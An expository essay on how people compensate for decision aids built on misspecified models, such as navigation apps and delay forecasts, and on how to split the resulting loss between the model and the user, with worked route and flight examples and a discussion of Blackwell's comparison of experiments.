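# How people compensate for a decision aid built on a wrong model, and how to tell the model's share of the loss from their own

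## Decision aids built on a wrong model

A decision aid gives a person a recommendation, score or forecast and leaves the decision to them. Navigation apps, clinical risk scores and weather forecasts are examples. Every aid relies on a model, which is a simplified account of how the things the aid can measure relate to the outcome the person cares about, and that account is always wrong somewhere. The person may compensate for part of the model's error by deciding well, but they may also add errors of their own and end up worse off than if they had followed the aid.

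A navigation app might recommend routes using a road map and live traffic speeds but have no data on roadworks. When builders close a lane on Monday morning, the app keeps recommending the same road. One driver notices the warning signs, remembers a parallel street and turns off early. Another stays on the recommended route and gets stuck in the queue. Both had the same advice, so the difference in their arrival times comes from how they used it. But drivers may be unable to avoid some of the delay, because even an attentive driver will get stuck if the signs are beyond the last turning.

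A columnist for the Polish technology site Spider's Web describes a four-and-a-half-hour drive from Warsaw to Tarnów in *Przestałem ufać Mapom Google'a. Trzy grzechy nawigacji, przez które tracę nerwy* (2026). At a temporary roundabout, Google Maps directed him to turn left from the middle lane, which neither the layout nor the law allowed. He says the app infers that roads are open from moving phones, so a few builders' cars crossing a closed site can make it look passable. That can't be the whole mechanism, because Google also uses data from public authorities, according to Kurir's *Haos zbog jedne greške na Google Maps-u*, a Serbian news report. The columnist responded by going back to reading the road signs, though one driver's experience doesn't show how often the app fails.

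### Decision problems and strategies

*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) defines a decision problem in a way that makes such cases easier to describe precisely. A person does not yet know some state of the world, such as whether a flight will be late. They have information correlated with that state, called a signal, such as the carrier, the departure time or a model's forecast. They choose from a set of actions, here to book or not to book, and each pairing of an action with a state has a payoff.

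In their example, the traveller scores 0.5 for booking a flight that is punctual and −1 for booking one that is late. Not booking scores −0.5 if the flight is punctual and 0.8 if it is late. If *p* is the chance of a delay, booking scores 0.5 − 1.5*p* on average and not booking scores −0.5 + 1.3*p*, so the traveller should book whenever *p* is below 1/2.8, or about 36%.

Because of that threshold, a forecast can be informative without being useful. One that moves the traveller's estimate from 10% to 30% has no value for this decision, since the traveller books either way; *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) makes the general point. The threshold also sets the standard for judging the traveller. Someone who books at *p* = 20% decided correctly, even if they then spend three hours at the gate. Hullman and colleagues want researchers to score people against the best decision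 their information allowed, not against the outcome.

A decision strategy is the rule a person uses to turn the aid's output, and whatever else they can see, into a choice. Two strategies are standard. A person who weighs all the cues, or pieces of information, gives each one a weight, adds up the weights in favour of each option and chooses the option with the higher total. A person who decides on the best single cue chooses whichever option the most reliable cue favours, and moves to the next cue only to break a tie.

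Suppose flight A has the better punctuality record (weight 3), while flight B has the better departure hour (weight 2) and the better weather (weight 2). A traveller who weighs all the cues picks B, by 4 to 3. A second traveller, who uses only the cue with the most weight, picks A. If the screen no longer shows the weather, the first traveller switches to A, by 3 to 2, and the second still picks A. If B really is the better flight, the omission caused the first traveller's mistake but not the second's, because the second would have picked A anyway.

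The strategy people use depends partly on the situation. In *Decision Making with Incomplete Information*, a set of slides on military command, Canellas notes that experts tend to rely on fewer, more important cues. Canellas also links the choice of strategy to time pressure and missing information, and notes that an interface's design can change which cues stand out.

### Four ways for a model to be wrong

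A misspecified model has the wrong structure for its task. It may omit a relevant variable, include an irrelevant one, give variables the wrong weights, or combine them in the wrong functional form.

A route app that minimises travel time alone leaves danger out of its model. In *Drivers told to consider ignoring sat nav directions*, Lancefield reports that IAM RoadSmart, a British road-safety charity, urged drivers to question diversions onto country lanes. Rural roads carried 45% of Britain's traffic in 2024 and accounted for 60% of its road deaths, which is roughly 1.8 times as many deaths per unit of traffic as on other roads. A driver might want to weigh that risk against the few minutes saved.

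A flight-delay model that includes the colour of the aircraft has an irrelevant variable. If the blue planes in a small set of past flights happened to run late, the model will let colour affect every forecast it makes. A wrong weight is harder to notice. For example, a route model might count last month's average speeds as heavily as this morning's. Weights can also start out right and become wrong later. *A Brief CEDM Perspective on Wielding Models to Cope With Complexity* (Hegde, IJtsma and Rayo, 2026) describes models that become stale as the world they represent changes.

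A route model has the wrong form if, for example, it treats the travel time on each road as fixed, however many cars the app sends there. Such a model would miss the delays that diverted traffic can cause. In September 2026, Google Maps wrongly marked part of the A9, a main road in Scotland, as closed and diverted drivers onto a single-track lane between Dunkeld and Pitlochry. Kurir reports that a stretch that normally takes about ten minutes took up to 45. Loupia (2026), in *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes*, adds that residents of three villages could not get out.

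*2-Step Agent* (2026) contains a purer case, a regression model with no intercept, which forces the prediction line through zero even if the data don't pass there. A simulated decision-maker could still learn something useful from this model because it treated each prediction only as evidence about the data behind it. But a mistaken belief about the input variable, which had made no difference when the model was correct, could now do harm.

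The kind of error matters as well as its size. In *Consequences of misspecified mental models*, Martignoni, Menon and Siggelkow (2016) simulated managers whose mental model of their business either missed real links between choices or included links that did not exist. The two errors had opposite effects on how much the managers explored and, as a result, on performance. The study was of mental models, so its result applies to decision aids only by analogy.

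### Errors with a pattern and errors without one

Misspecification produces errors that follow a pattern. Let *x* be everything the user can observe about a case, and write the aid's error as *e* = *b*(*x*) + *u*, where *u* averages zero for every value of *x*. The errors follow a pattern when *b*(*x*) differs from zero for some cases. For example, the route app might be too optimistic at every building site and about right elsewhere. A user who recognises the site and knows roughly how far off the app is there can subtract *b*(*x*), but not *u*, because nothing the user can observe predicts *u*.

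Averaging many runs of a wrong model does not remove the pattern in its errors. Weather forecasters run a simulation many times from slightly different starting points, which deals well with uncertainty about today's conditions. But *Escape from model-land* (Thompson and Smith, 2019) points out that if the equations are slightly wrong, every run shares the fault. In a chaotic system, the forecast can then drift very far from the truth, so errors that follow a pattern are not always easy to correct.

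Learning the pattern depends on feedback. Thompson and Smith distinguish "weather-like" tasks, where people can repeatedly check forecasts against outcomes, from "climate-like" tasks, where the outcome arrives too late to help. A commuter who drives past the same roadworks every day has a weather-like task, unlike a tourist who passes them once.

The A9 closure does not fit neatly into either category. The input was false, but the model that processed it may have been sound. The false input misled every driver in the same direction for a whole weekend, so drivers could not distinguish it from a wrong model.

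### What a user can do with a flawed aid

The possible responses come down to five.

- Comply every time. This strategy, plain compliance, is sensible when the user has no way of telling good advice from bad, and occasionally disastrous. The Indian Express' *GPS error leaves Amazon driver stranded on Britain’s deadliest tidal path* tells of a delivery driver who followed GPS directions onto a footpath across the mud flats of the Thames Estuary, where the van stood through high tide.
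- Ignore the aid and decide unaided. The user escapes the model's errors and gives up everything it gets right.
- Correct the output by a constant, for instance by adding ten minutes to every predicted arrival. This works if the error is about the same everywhere. If the app is wrong only at building sites, the correction spoils the forecasts that were right.
- Override the aid in recognised cases, departing from its recommendation at the roadworks and following it otherwise. The user has to know the bad cases when they meet them.
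- Seek more information before deciding. A driver near the A9 could have checked with Transport Scotland, the national transport agency, which confirmed that the road was open. Checking takes time, and someone who checks every instruction hardly needs the app.

Experts also make such corrections. Thompson and Smith cite a United Nations climate assessment in which experts judged that the models' 90% range for global temperature in 2100 had only about a two-thirds chance of containing the real figure. They kept the models' output but lowered their confidence in it.

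### Why the source of a loss matters

In *Model blindness*, Parmar, Illingworth and Thomas (2021) gave that name to the poorer decisions people make when they adopt a misspecified model, which can filter out relevant information or present irrelevant information. Performance is model-limited when the aid's model keeps it below the optimum even if the person makes the best use of everything they can see. It is strategy-limited when the person's own strategy keeps it below what the aid and their other information allow. They also name a third category, context-limited performance, but the choice between repairing an aid and training its user depends on the first two.

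A model-limited loss calls for a better model or more information. On the A9, drivers believed that the main road was shut, and most could see nothing to contradict this. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) argues that any fair measure of reliance must allow for how little the person knew when deciding, and by that standard many of those drivers did nothing wrong. They needed Google to remove the false closure, and a course on alert driving would have helped them little. The van on the mud flats looks more like a failure of strategy, since a driver can see where a road ends, though the van went out in the evening and it is unclear how much was visible.

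A strategy-limited loss calls for training or a better display, and improving the model may not reduce it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) proves a related split for squared error and similar measures of loss. The benefit of AI advice over deciding alone equals what the advice could add to the person's own knowledge if they used it perfectly, minus a penalty for how they actually use it. When the penalty is larger, the advice makes their decisions worse.

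Their medical example shows how large the penalty might be. A disease affects 0.1% of patients, and a doctor and a program each catch 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from one means a 6.5% chance of disease. Flags from both mean an 83.1% chance if the two used separate evidence. If both used the same X-ray, the second flag adds little, and a doctor who treats it as independent confirmation will be far too confident that the patient has the disease. To avoid this error, the doctor needs to know what data the program used.

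Two theoretical proposals address this gap. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) proposes an aid that highlights the key features of a case instead of giving a prediction, so that people can combine those features with what only they know. *Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) argues that users of opaque systems need a working idea of how the system processes information, as well as an understanding of the task. Any remedy has to fit the cause of the loss. A clearer display mainly helps with misreading, but Hullman and colleagues also trace human losses to wrong prior beliefs, poor updating of beliefs, and choosing the wrong action given one's beliefs.

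The loss caused by the model and the loss caused by its user are not independent. Amin and colleagues warn that people may misuse a more valuable aid more severely, so improving the model can increase the user's share of the loss.

### Kinds of evidence

Theory can establish which errors a person could undo with the information they have, but not whether anyone undoes all of them. Simulation splits the loss exactly between the model and the person, because the programmer knows the true state of the world and can run any strategy against it, but the split holds only for the strategies the programmer included. Researchers can estimate the split from real people's decisions by using the correlations between cues, judgements and outcomes, as long as someone recorded the cues.

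In the laboratory, experimenters can put a known error into the model, as some did with route advice in 2023, or give participants a fact that the model lacks. They can also vary the explanations, the feedback and the freedom to override. These experiments show what people do, though usually with low stakes and little practice. Researchers can blame a loss on the user only if participants had enough information to work out the best decision, and in many experiments they did not. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions, of which 39 drew conclusions about flaws in human decision-making. Only 10 of the 39 had given participants enough information in even one condition.

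Records of decision aids in daily use cover experienced people making decisions with real consequences, but the researcher rarely knows what the user saw. A doctor's override that looks like a mistake in the file may have been based on something the doctor noticed at the bedside. The records also usually lack the outcome of the decision not taken.

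## How to separate the model's share of the loss from the user's

To divide a loss between an aid's model and its user, a researcher has to know how well that user could have done with the same aid.

### The 2021 framework

In their abstract, Parmar and colleagues describe model blindness as a problem of model-based decision support systems, which are common in fields such as emergency management and military command. An app that routes ambulances, for example, might leave out relevant information, such as roadworks, and show irrelevant information, such as closures on streets the ambulance would not use.

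Besides the three categories of performance, Parmar and colleagues propose a theoretical "confluence model" of how operators perform under model blindness, a framework for evaluating model blindness empirically, and mitigation strategies for designers and developers. They also report a simulation that shows how model blindness affects performance. Like any simulation, it covers only the strategies its programmers included, so it is weak evidence about how much real operators lose. They intend their recommendations for evaluating a system's limitations before it is deployed.

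For that purpose, the decomposition below expresses model-limited and strategy-limited performance as amounts of loss. This formalisation does not come from the 2021 abstract, and it has no term for context-limited performance.

### A loss in two parts

Set the loss at zero for someone who knows everything relevant and always takes the best option. Any other way of deciding has an expected loss, which is the average amount by which it falls short of that ideal. Write *L*(comply) for the expected loss under plain compliance, *L*(best) for the loss under the best use of the aid, and *L*(user) for the loss of the actual person. Then

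*L*(user) = *L*(best) + [*L*(user) − *L*(best)].

*L*(best) is the model-limited part of the loss, and the term in brackets is the strategy-limited part. Compensation is *L*(comply) − *L*(user), and the most anyone could achieve is *L*(comply) − *L*(best).

In a hypothetical example, a driver chooses between two routes on every trip. Traffic alone always makes one of them 10 minutes quicker, and the app recommends that one because it accounts for traffic but not roadworks. On 80% of trips, roadworks make no difference. On 10%, they add 20 minutes to the recommended route's advantage, making it 30 minutes quicker. On the other 10%, they shift the comparison by 20 minutes the other way, making the recommended route 10 minutes slower. These last trips are called conflicts here.

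A driver who always follows the app's advice loses 10 minutes on a tenth of his trips, an average of 1.0 minute a trip. He loses no time when the roadworks favour the recommended route, because the app's advice is still right even though its estimate of the time difference between the routes is off by 20 minutes.

Now suppose a local radio station reports 60% of the conflicts and never gives a false alarm. The best strategy is to switch routes when the radio reports a conflict and to comply otherwise. Out of 100 trips, 94 have no report. Complying is best on these because, although four of them still have a conflict, the recommended route is 11.3 minutes quicker on average across the 94. The best strategy therefore loses 10 minutes on 4% of trips, an average of 0.4 minutes a trip.

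A driver who acts on only half the reports gets caught on 7% of trips and loses 0.7 minutes a trip. Of this, 0.4 is model-limited and 0.3 is strategy-limited. He saves 0.3 minutes a trip compared with plain compliance, half of the 0.6 he could have saved.

If he also overrides the app at random on 5% of the trips without a reported conflict, his loss rises by 0.53 minutes to 1.23 minutes, which is more than if he had complied every time.

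| Driver's strategy | Loss (minutes a trip) | Model-limited | Strategy-limited | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always complies | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Makes the best use of the app and radio | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Acts on half the reports | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Acts on half the reports and also overrides at random | 1.23 | 0.40 | 0.83 | −0.23 |

A few random overrides are enough to cancel the benefit of the good ones. An override on a reported conflict saves 10 minutes, while a random one adds 11.3 minutes on average, because the driver sometimes abandons a route that is 30 minutes quicker. This driver breaks even if he overrides at random on about 2.8% of the trips without a report.

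A strategy-limited loss need not be the user's fault. Suppose the 5% of overrides happen because the app flashes a warning about roadworks on a street that neither route uses. A perfect user would ignore the warning, so *L*(best) stays at 0.4 and the whole 0.53 minutes counts as strategy-limited. But the designers caused that loss and could remove it by deleting the warning. Of the two mechanisms in the 2021 framework, filtering out relevant information can raise the model-limited loss, while merely displaying irrelevant information raises only the strategy-limited loss. Using an irrelevant variable to compute the recommendation can also raise the model-limited loss, because the user may be unable to remove its effect.

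### Where the user's part comes from

The strategy-limited loss can be split further by cause. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2025), the published version of their paper on decision problems, lists four points at which a person can fall behind a rational agent with the same information.

- Prior loss comes from wrong beliefs held before the signal arrives. The driver may think that roadworks never add more than five minutes, in which case a report gives him no reason to switch.
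- Receiver loss comes from failing to extract the information in the signal. He has the radio turned down, or he mishears the name of the road.
- Updating loss comes from revising a belief by the wrong amount. He hears the report correctly but gives it too little weight.
- Optimisation loss comes from choosing the wrong action given what he believes. He knows that the other route is quicker and drives past the turning.

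Suppose that, out of every ten reports, the driver fails to hear two, gives too little weight to two, and misses the turning after one. Using each tenth of the reports properly would save him 0.06 minutes a trip. His strategy-limited loss of 0.30 minutes is then 0.12 minutes of receiver loss, 0.12 of updating loss and 0.06 of optimisation loss. A louder radio would reduce only the receiver loss.

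The random overrides are harder to classify, because they can come from either of two errors that a log of routes might not distinguish. One driver may believe that the app fails in the rain, and switch routes whenever it rains. If rain is unrelated to roadworks, his overrides are random with respect to the conflicts, and his loss comes from a wrong prior. Another driver may know that about 4% of trips without a report hide a conflict, and switch on about 4% of them to match. His beliefs are accurate, but at those odds he should never switch, so his loss is an optimisation loss.

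To distinguish them, a researcher can ask people what they believe. Hullman and colleagues recommend paying for stated probabilities under a proper scoring rule, which is a payment formula that gives people the highest expected reward for reporting their true beliefs. They warn that someone who misunderstood the task could show any of the four losses, so every test for a particular bias also tests whether participants understood the instructions.

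Hullman and colleagues also mention a method by Wu and others that uses a "calibrated" version of the person being studied. This is an imagined rational agent who sees only what the driver chose, knows how such choices have turned out in the past, and uses this to pick the better route. If the agent does better than the driver, the difference is the loss from acting badly on information that the driver's choices still contain. The remaining gap, between the agent and the best use of the aid, is the loss from information that the choices don't reflect.

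The route example shows that the method can misclassify losses. The driver who ignores half the reports and overrides at random switches on 7.7% of trips, and his switches make him 0.23 minutes a trip worse off. The imagined agent would therefore comply every time and lose 1.0 minutes a trip. The method then attributes 0.23 minutes of the driver's loss to optimisation and 0.6 to lost information. But the random overrides actually add 0.53 minutes to his loss. Because they outnumber the good overrides and mask them, the method counts part of the loss from random switching as lost information. Hullman and colleagues leave the unbiased estimation of separate losses to future work.

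### The gain from AI advice

The theorem by Amin and colleagues on the benefit of AI advice makes a similar split but measures it from a different starting point. Let *H* be what the person knows, *A* the AI's output, and *v*(*A* | *H*) the expected loss that *A* could save someone who already had *H* and used both perfectly. The identity is then

loss of the human alone − loss of the human with AI = *v*(*A* | *H*) − penalty for misuse.

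Amin and colleagues use "misspecified" to describe the person's decision rule, not the aid. The identity has no separate term for errors in the aid's model. These errors appear only as a lower *v*(*A* | *H*), and some don't lower it at all. For example, an app that underestimates every journey by exactly ten minutes is worth as much as an accurate one, because a perfect user would add the ten minutes.

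The theorem covers squared error and other Bregman losses. For any loss function, a researcher can find the excess over best use by subtraction. With squared error, this excess depends only on the gap between the person's estimate and the best one. If the best estimate of a journey is 40 minutes and the driver guesses 46, the average excess is 6², or 36, because the random variation in journey times averages out. A researcher who knew the best estimates could therefore measure misuse without waiting for outcomes. This shortcut doesn't work for the time lost by choosing the wrong one of two routes, because that isn't a Bregman loss.

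Their leading example of misuse is counting shared evidence twice, which they call correlation neglect. To see how this enters the identity, suppose a doctor wants to estimate the severity of an illness, on a scale where severity has a variance of 1. She has four test results, each equal to the true severity plus independent noise, also with a variance of 1. Her best estimate has an expected squared error of 0.2.

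A program then reports the average of two of those four results. The average adds no information about the patient, so its marginal value is zero. If she treats it as fresh evidence, she counts two results twice and her expected squared error rises to 11/49, or about 0.224, a penalty of 0.024 compared with having no program.

If one of the program's two results is new to her, she still counts the other one twice, but her error falls to 9/49, or about 0.184. That is better than working alone, though not as good as the 0.179 she could reach by allowing for the overlap. The harm from correlation neglect therefore depends on how much of the program's evidence she already has. For intermediate levels of overlap, Amin and colleagues find that a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse and a sufficiently strong one improves them. In their model, if people never learn to use the advice better,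 it eventually becomes better to leave the decision to the AI alone.

The starting point of the identity matters because a person can do better with an aid than without it and still do worse than the aid alone. Suppose that a driver without the app doesn't know which route is faster in the traffic, so he avoids any route named in radio warnings and otherwise tosses a coin. He loses 5.7 minutes a trip. A perfect user of the app loses 0.4, so the app is worth 5.3 minutes. A driver who ignores half the reports and overrides at random loses 0.83 minutes more than the perfect user, which leaves him a gain of 4.47. Yet his compensation is −0.23, meaning he loses 0.23 minutes more than the app would alone. His gain over driving unaided helps determine whether to give him the app at all, and his compensation helps determine whether to let him override it.

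Testing the identity in an experiment is also difficult because the theorem's "human alone" makes perfect use of *H*, which real people seldom do. A driver who ignored the radio and tossed a coin on every trip would lose 6.0 minutes, compared with 5.7 for a driver who used the radio perfectly. If real drivers ignored the radio in this way, comparing their losses with and without the app could overstate the app's benefit by 0.3 minutes, because the identity leaves out the loss from ignoring the radio.

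### Estimating each part from real decisions

The probabilities are given in the route example, but with real decisions a researcher has to estimate the terms. Plain compliance is the easiest to estimate because the researcher only has to replay the aid's recommendations, provided that someone knows how the rejected option would have turned out.

To estimate the best use of the aid, the researcher looks for the rule that would have performed best given everything the user could see. The researcher has to score the rule on new cases, because scoring it on the cases used to fit it would make it look better than it is and make the users look worse by comparison.

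A missing cue causes the opposite error. Suppose the researcher doesn't know about the radio. The best rule she can find is plain compliance, with a loss of 1.0. The driver who acts on half the reports loses 0.7, so his strategy-limited loss comes out as −0.3. That is impossible, and it is a sign that he knew something the records lack. The driver who also overrides at random produces no impossible figure, so the researcher would attribute 1.0 of his loss to the model and 0.23 to his strategy, when the true figures are 0.4 and 0.83. If researchers can't work out the best rule, they can use the lens model instead, which relies on correlations between cues, judgements and outcomes.

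Rare conflicts also require a lot of data. The driver who acts on half the reports departs from the aid's advice on only 3% of trips, so estimating his 0.3 minutes of compensation with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 290 trips. Hullman and colleagues advise researchers to simulate a study before running it, partly to find out whether it can distinguish good use of a signal from no use.

The comparison between driver and app also depends on how choices are scored. A driver who acts on half the reports and overrides the app at random on 3% of the other trips takes the slower route on 9.6% of trips, compared with 10% if he always followed the app. He makes more correct choices than the app but loses slightly more time, 1.02 minutes a trip instead of 1.00. If the experimenter pays for correct choices and then analyses minutes, a driver who did just what the payment rewarded could appear to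 have a poor strategy. This fault is common among the 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that Hullman and colleagues assessed. Only seven analysed the results with the same scoring rule that they used to reward participants, and 25 clearly did not.

Even an accurate estimate of the model-limited loss overstates what a better model could save, because the loss is measured against a person who knows everything, including things no aid could predict. If a quarter of the unreported conflicts come from water mains that burst after the driver sets off, designers cannot eliminate 0.1 of the 0.4 minutes.

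A repair can also reduce the strategy-limited part. Suppose the designers feed the radio's reports into the app. A perfect user gains nothing, since he was already acting on them. The driver who used to act on half of them now gets the right recommendation every time the radio reports a conflict, and his loss falls from 0.7 to 0.4 minutes. Before the repair, his 0.3 minutes of strategy-limited loss looked like something to fix by training him. Hegde and colleagues recommend evaluating the performance of the person and the model together, and cases like this support that recommendation.

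How the loss divides between the two parts also depends on what counts as information the user has. If the driver never turns the radio on, he loses 1.0 minute a trip. An analyst who thinks he should have been listening will call 0.6 of that minute strategy-limited, while one who thinks a driver already has enough to attend to will call all of it model-limited. Researchers can't decide between these views from the data, so they have to state which information they expect people to use and why.

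### Ignorance and poor strategy

The best use of the aid is a demanding standard. To meet it, a driver must know that the app ignores roadworks, that the radio never gives a false alarm, and that a reported conflict outweighs the traffic. Someone who installed the app yesterday knows none of this. If the researcher measures him against that standard, his ignorance of how the aid errs will look like bad judgement.

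Hullman and colleagues invent a study to illustrate a closely related mistake. Five hundred participants each decide whether to book 20 flights using a model that predicts delays. They start with $10 and lose 50 cents for each wrong choice. The instructions give the model's accuracy, 80%, but not the share of flights that run late, and nobody receives feedback. Participants who also see explanations of the predictions follow wrong ones more often, and the fictional researchers conclude that explanations promote over-reliance.

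That conclusion doesn't follow, because the participants couldn't have worked out the best choice. Suppose the model correctly predicts 80% of late flights and 80% of punctual ones. If half of all flights run late, a prediction of delay means an 80% chance of one, and the participant should not book. If only 10% run late, the same prediction means a 31% chance, and the participant should book. Each prediction in the invented study also comes with a confidence figure, but the instructions don't explain what it is conditional on, so it doesn't supply the missing probability.

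A fairer standard in such cases is an ideal learner, meaning a rational agent who starts with the same information as the user and gets the same feedback. Hullman and colleagues provide the basis for it. When a study conveys the true probabilities only approximately, for instance through a sample of past cases, they expect a rational agent to reason from that approximation, and to revise it when the study gives feedback. Adding the learner to the decomposition splits the strategy-limited part in two:

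*L*(user) = *L*(best) + [*L*(learner) − *L*(best)] + [*L*(user) − *L*(learner)].

The first bracket is the cost of ignorance, which even perfect reasoning could not have avoided. What remains in the second is poor strategy.

Suppose the app shows the driver how long both routes took after each trip. An ideal learner starts doubtful of the radio, as if he had already heard three reports, one right and two wrong. Switching saves 10 minutes if the report is right and adds 10 if it is wrong, so he should switch once he puts the chance that a report is right above one half. If he puts it at exactly one half, he stays with the app.

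Before the first report, he puts the chance that it is right at 1/3 and complies. It turns out to be right, so he raises his estimate to 2/4 and complies again. The second report is also right, so he raises his estimate to 3/5 and switches from then on. Over 100 trips with six reported conflicts and four unreported ones, he loses 20 minutes while learning and 40 minutes on the unreported conflicts, an average of 0.6 minutes a trip.

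The real driver acts on three of the six reports and loses 0.7 minutes. Of his 0.3 minutes of strategy-limited loss, 0.2 comes from ignorance and 0.1 from poor strategy. A sentence in the app's instructions, saying that the app ignores roadworks and that the radio is reliable on them, might have prevented most of this loss. Over the next 100 trips, the learner loses 0.4 minutes. If the driver still loses 0.7, he can no longer blame any of the difference on ignorance.

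The answer therefore depends on when the researcher measures and how quickly the feedback lets people learn. Hullman and colleagues note that a single trial teaches very little, so studies that rely on feedback tend to need many trials. A commuter who makes ten trips a week would get a useful report about once every 12 days, or two or three in a month. A laboratory session of 20 trips would usually contain one such report or none.

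The learner's starting belief is the weakest part of this benchmark, because someone has to choose it. A driver who trusts the radio from the first day loses only 0.4 minutes a trip over the first hundred trips. He beats the supposedly ideal learner because his starting belief happened to be closer to the truth, not because he reasoned better. Researchers can reduce the problem by asking participants for their beliefs at the start, or by giving everyone the same past cases to study.

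Feedback outside the laboratory is usually less complete than in this example. A driver learns how long his own route took but can only guess about the other one. An ideal learner might therefore take the other route now and then to find out, accepting a slower trip. Some of the overrides that look random in a new user's record may be tests of this kind, which make sense only for someone with many more trips ahead of him.

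## Which model errors a better strategy can undo

The most a user can recover from a model's error depends on how much information the error removes from the aid's output. If an app always reports half the true delay, a user who knows this can double the figure and lose nothing. But if the app shows "15 minutes" for every delay of 15 minutes or more, users can't tell a 20-minute delay from a two-hour one, even if they know about the cap, without another source such as a departure board.

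### Blackwell's comparison of experiments

The statistician David Blackwell gave the general rule in 1951. He compared "experiments", meaning sources of information about an unknown state of the world. He showed that source A is at least as good as source B for every decision exactly when someone with only A's output could imitate B by adding noise to it. B is then called a garbling of A.

Suppose a road is blocked half the time, and a roadside sensor reports "blocked" or "clear" and is right 90% of the time in either case. One app passes the readings on. A second has a programming error that reverses every reading, so it is right 10% of the time. A third replaces half the readings, chosen at random, with the result of a coin toss, so it is right 70% of the time. A driver who knows about the reversal can be right 90% of the time by assuming the opposite of what the second app reports. Nobody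 can do better than 70% with the third app, even though its reports are right far more often than the second app's.

Formally, let *P*<sub>A</sub>(*a* | *θ*) be the probability that source A shows *a* when the state is *θ*. B is a garbling of A if there are probabilities *K*(*b* | *a*), the same for every state, such that

*P*<sub>B</sub>(*b* | *θ*) = Σ<sub>*a*</sub> *K*(*b* | *a*) *P*<sub>A</sub>(*a* | *θ*).

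Blackwell's theorem states that B is a garbling of A if and only if the best use of A does at least as well as the best use of B, whatever the prior beliefs, actions and payoffs. For the coin-tossing app, *K* keeps a reading with probability 0.75 and flips it with probability 0.25, so the app's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70%. For the reversing app, *K* flips every reading. Flipping them all again restores the original readings, so the two sources are garblings of each other and worth the same.

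A garbled signal is never better than the original, but it can be just as good for a particular decision. If the only detour is so long that the driver would stay on the road even at a 90% chance of a blockage, all three apps are equally useless to him. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is therefore slightly too strong in describing a garbled signal as "uniformly worse".

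Many pairs of aids can't be ranked. An app that leaves out roadworks and an app that leaves out the weather are usually not garblings of each other, so which one is better depends on the trip. Researchers can test whether a ranking exists by scoring aids on a family of simple payoff rules that together stand in for all decision problems. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) did this with several image-recognition models. One of them, VisionTransformer, scored highest on every rule, though its overall lead was slight.

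The same theory helps distinguish people who have learned something from people who have only changed how they express their judgements. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), participants judged how likely it was that a cell was a blast, an immature blood cell. If someone shrinks every estimate towards 50% by the same formula, the estimates still carry the same information, because the researchers can fit the formula and reverse it. After this recalibration, they check whether the later judgements are more spread out around the same average. For example, if half the cells are blasts, a person who always answers 50% is well calibrated, and so is one who correctly answers 90% for half the cells and 10% for the rest, but the second person's judgements are better for any decision. The researchers expected participants who saw the AI's probabilities to make more informative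 judgements than those who saw only its category, because a category gives a 55% case and a 95% case the same label, and the user cannot tell from the label which is which.

What counts as lost information also depends on what else the user can see. In *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), Amin and colleagues therefore measure how much a rational decision-maker could gain by adding a new signal to the information that human decisions already contain, rather than relying on the AI's score alone. Assuming an ideal user, each model in the comparison of image models added at least 20% of the total available information value to what the human decisions contained, and the human decisions contained information that every model lacked.

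### Wrong weights and irrelevant variables

Most misspecified models distort some information and leave the rest intact. Suppose congestion and weather independently shift a flight's delay from its average by *c* and *w* minutes, each normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5. The total deviation from the average is *c* + *w*. A traveller with no app, who always expects the average delay, has a typical (root-mean-square) error of 7.1 minutes.

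An app that gives the weather three times its proper weight reports *c* + 3*w* when the correct value is *c* + *w*. A traveller who takes the report at face value is off by 2*w*, typically 10 minutes, and would do better without the app. If he can see the weather and knows both weights, he can subtract 2*w* and get the exact answer. If he can't see the weather, he can multiply the reported deviation by 0.4, the factor that minimises the squared error. That leaves an error of 0.6*c* − 0.2*w*, typically 3.2 minutes.

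An irrelevant variable affects predictions much like noise. Suppose the app reports *c* + *w* + *k*, where *k* depends on the colour of the aircraft and also has a standard deviation of 5 minutes. A traveller who sees the plane and knows what the app adds for each colour can subtract *k*. One who can't do this does best to multiply the reported deviation by two-thirds, but that reduces the typical error only from 5 minutes to 4.1.

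| What the app does | Typical error if the user believes it (minutes) | Best correction without seeing the cue | Best correction when the user sees the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triples the weight of the weather | 10.0 | 3.2 | 0 |
| Leaves the weather out | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| Adds the aircraft's colour | 5.0 | 4.1 | 0 |

Of the three apps, the one that triples the weather's weight is the worst for a traveller who believes it, but the best for one who knows its flaw and can't see the weather, because its output still contains information about the weather. The output of the app that leaves the weather out contains none. A designer who deletes a variable because they don't trust it therefore protects naive users but deprives expert users of information they could have used.

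All these corrections require the aid to give a number. If the app shows only "late" or "on time", a traveller who can see a storm can't adjust the app's estimate, because he doesn't know whether it was just over the cutoff or an hour over it. He can override the app in bad weather, but some of those overrides will be wrong.

### Errors that seldom show

A user also has to find out that an error exists. If each trip has an independent one-in-ten chance of showing the error, the chance of not seeing it in 20 trips is about 12% (0.9<sup>20</sup>). One bad trip may not be enough to reveal a pattern, and the chance of seeing the error fewer than twice is 39%. If the error shows on only one trip in a hundred, the chance of not seeing it in 20 trips rises to 82%, and most users would have no reason to doubt the aid.

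Poor feedback makes this worse. If the user learns the outcome of only half the trips, at random, the chance of seeing no error in 20 trips rises from 12% to 36%. If each outcome arrives ten trips late, the user has seen only ten outcomes by the twentieth trip, and the chance is 35%.

Noise causes a different problem, because the user sees the bad outcome but can't tell what caused it. Suppose 10% of trips have a model error and all of these run late, as do 20% of the other trips. Then 28% of all trips run late, and model errors account for only 36% of those. With a sound aid, 20% of trips would run late, and a standard test needs about 170 trips to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A driver will learn faster by comparing trips with and without roadworks, but only if he thinks of roadworks as a possible cause.

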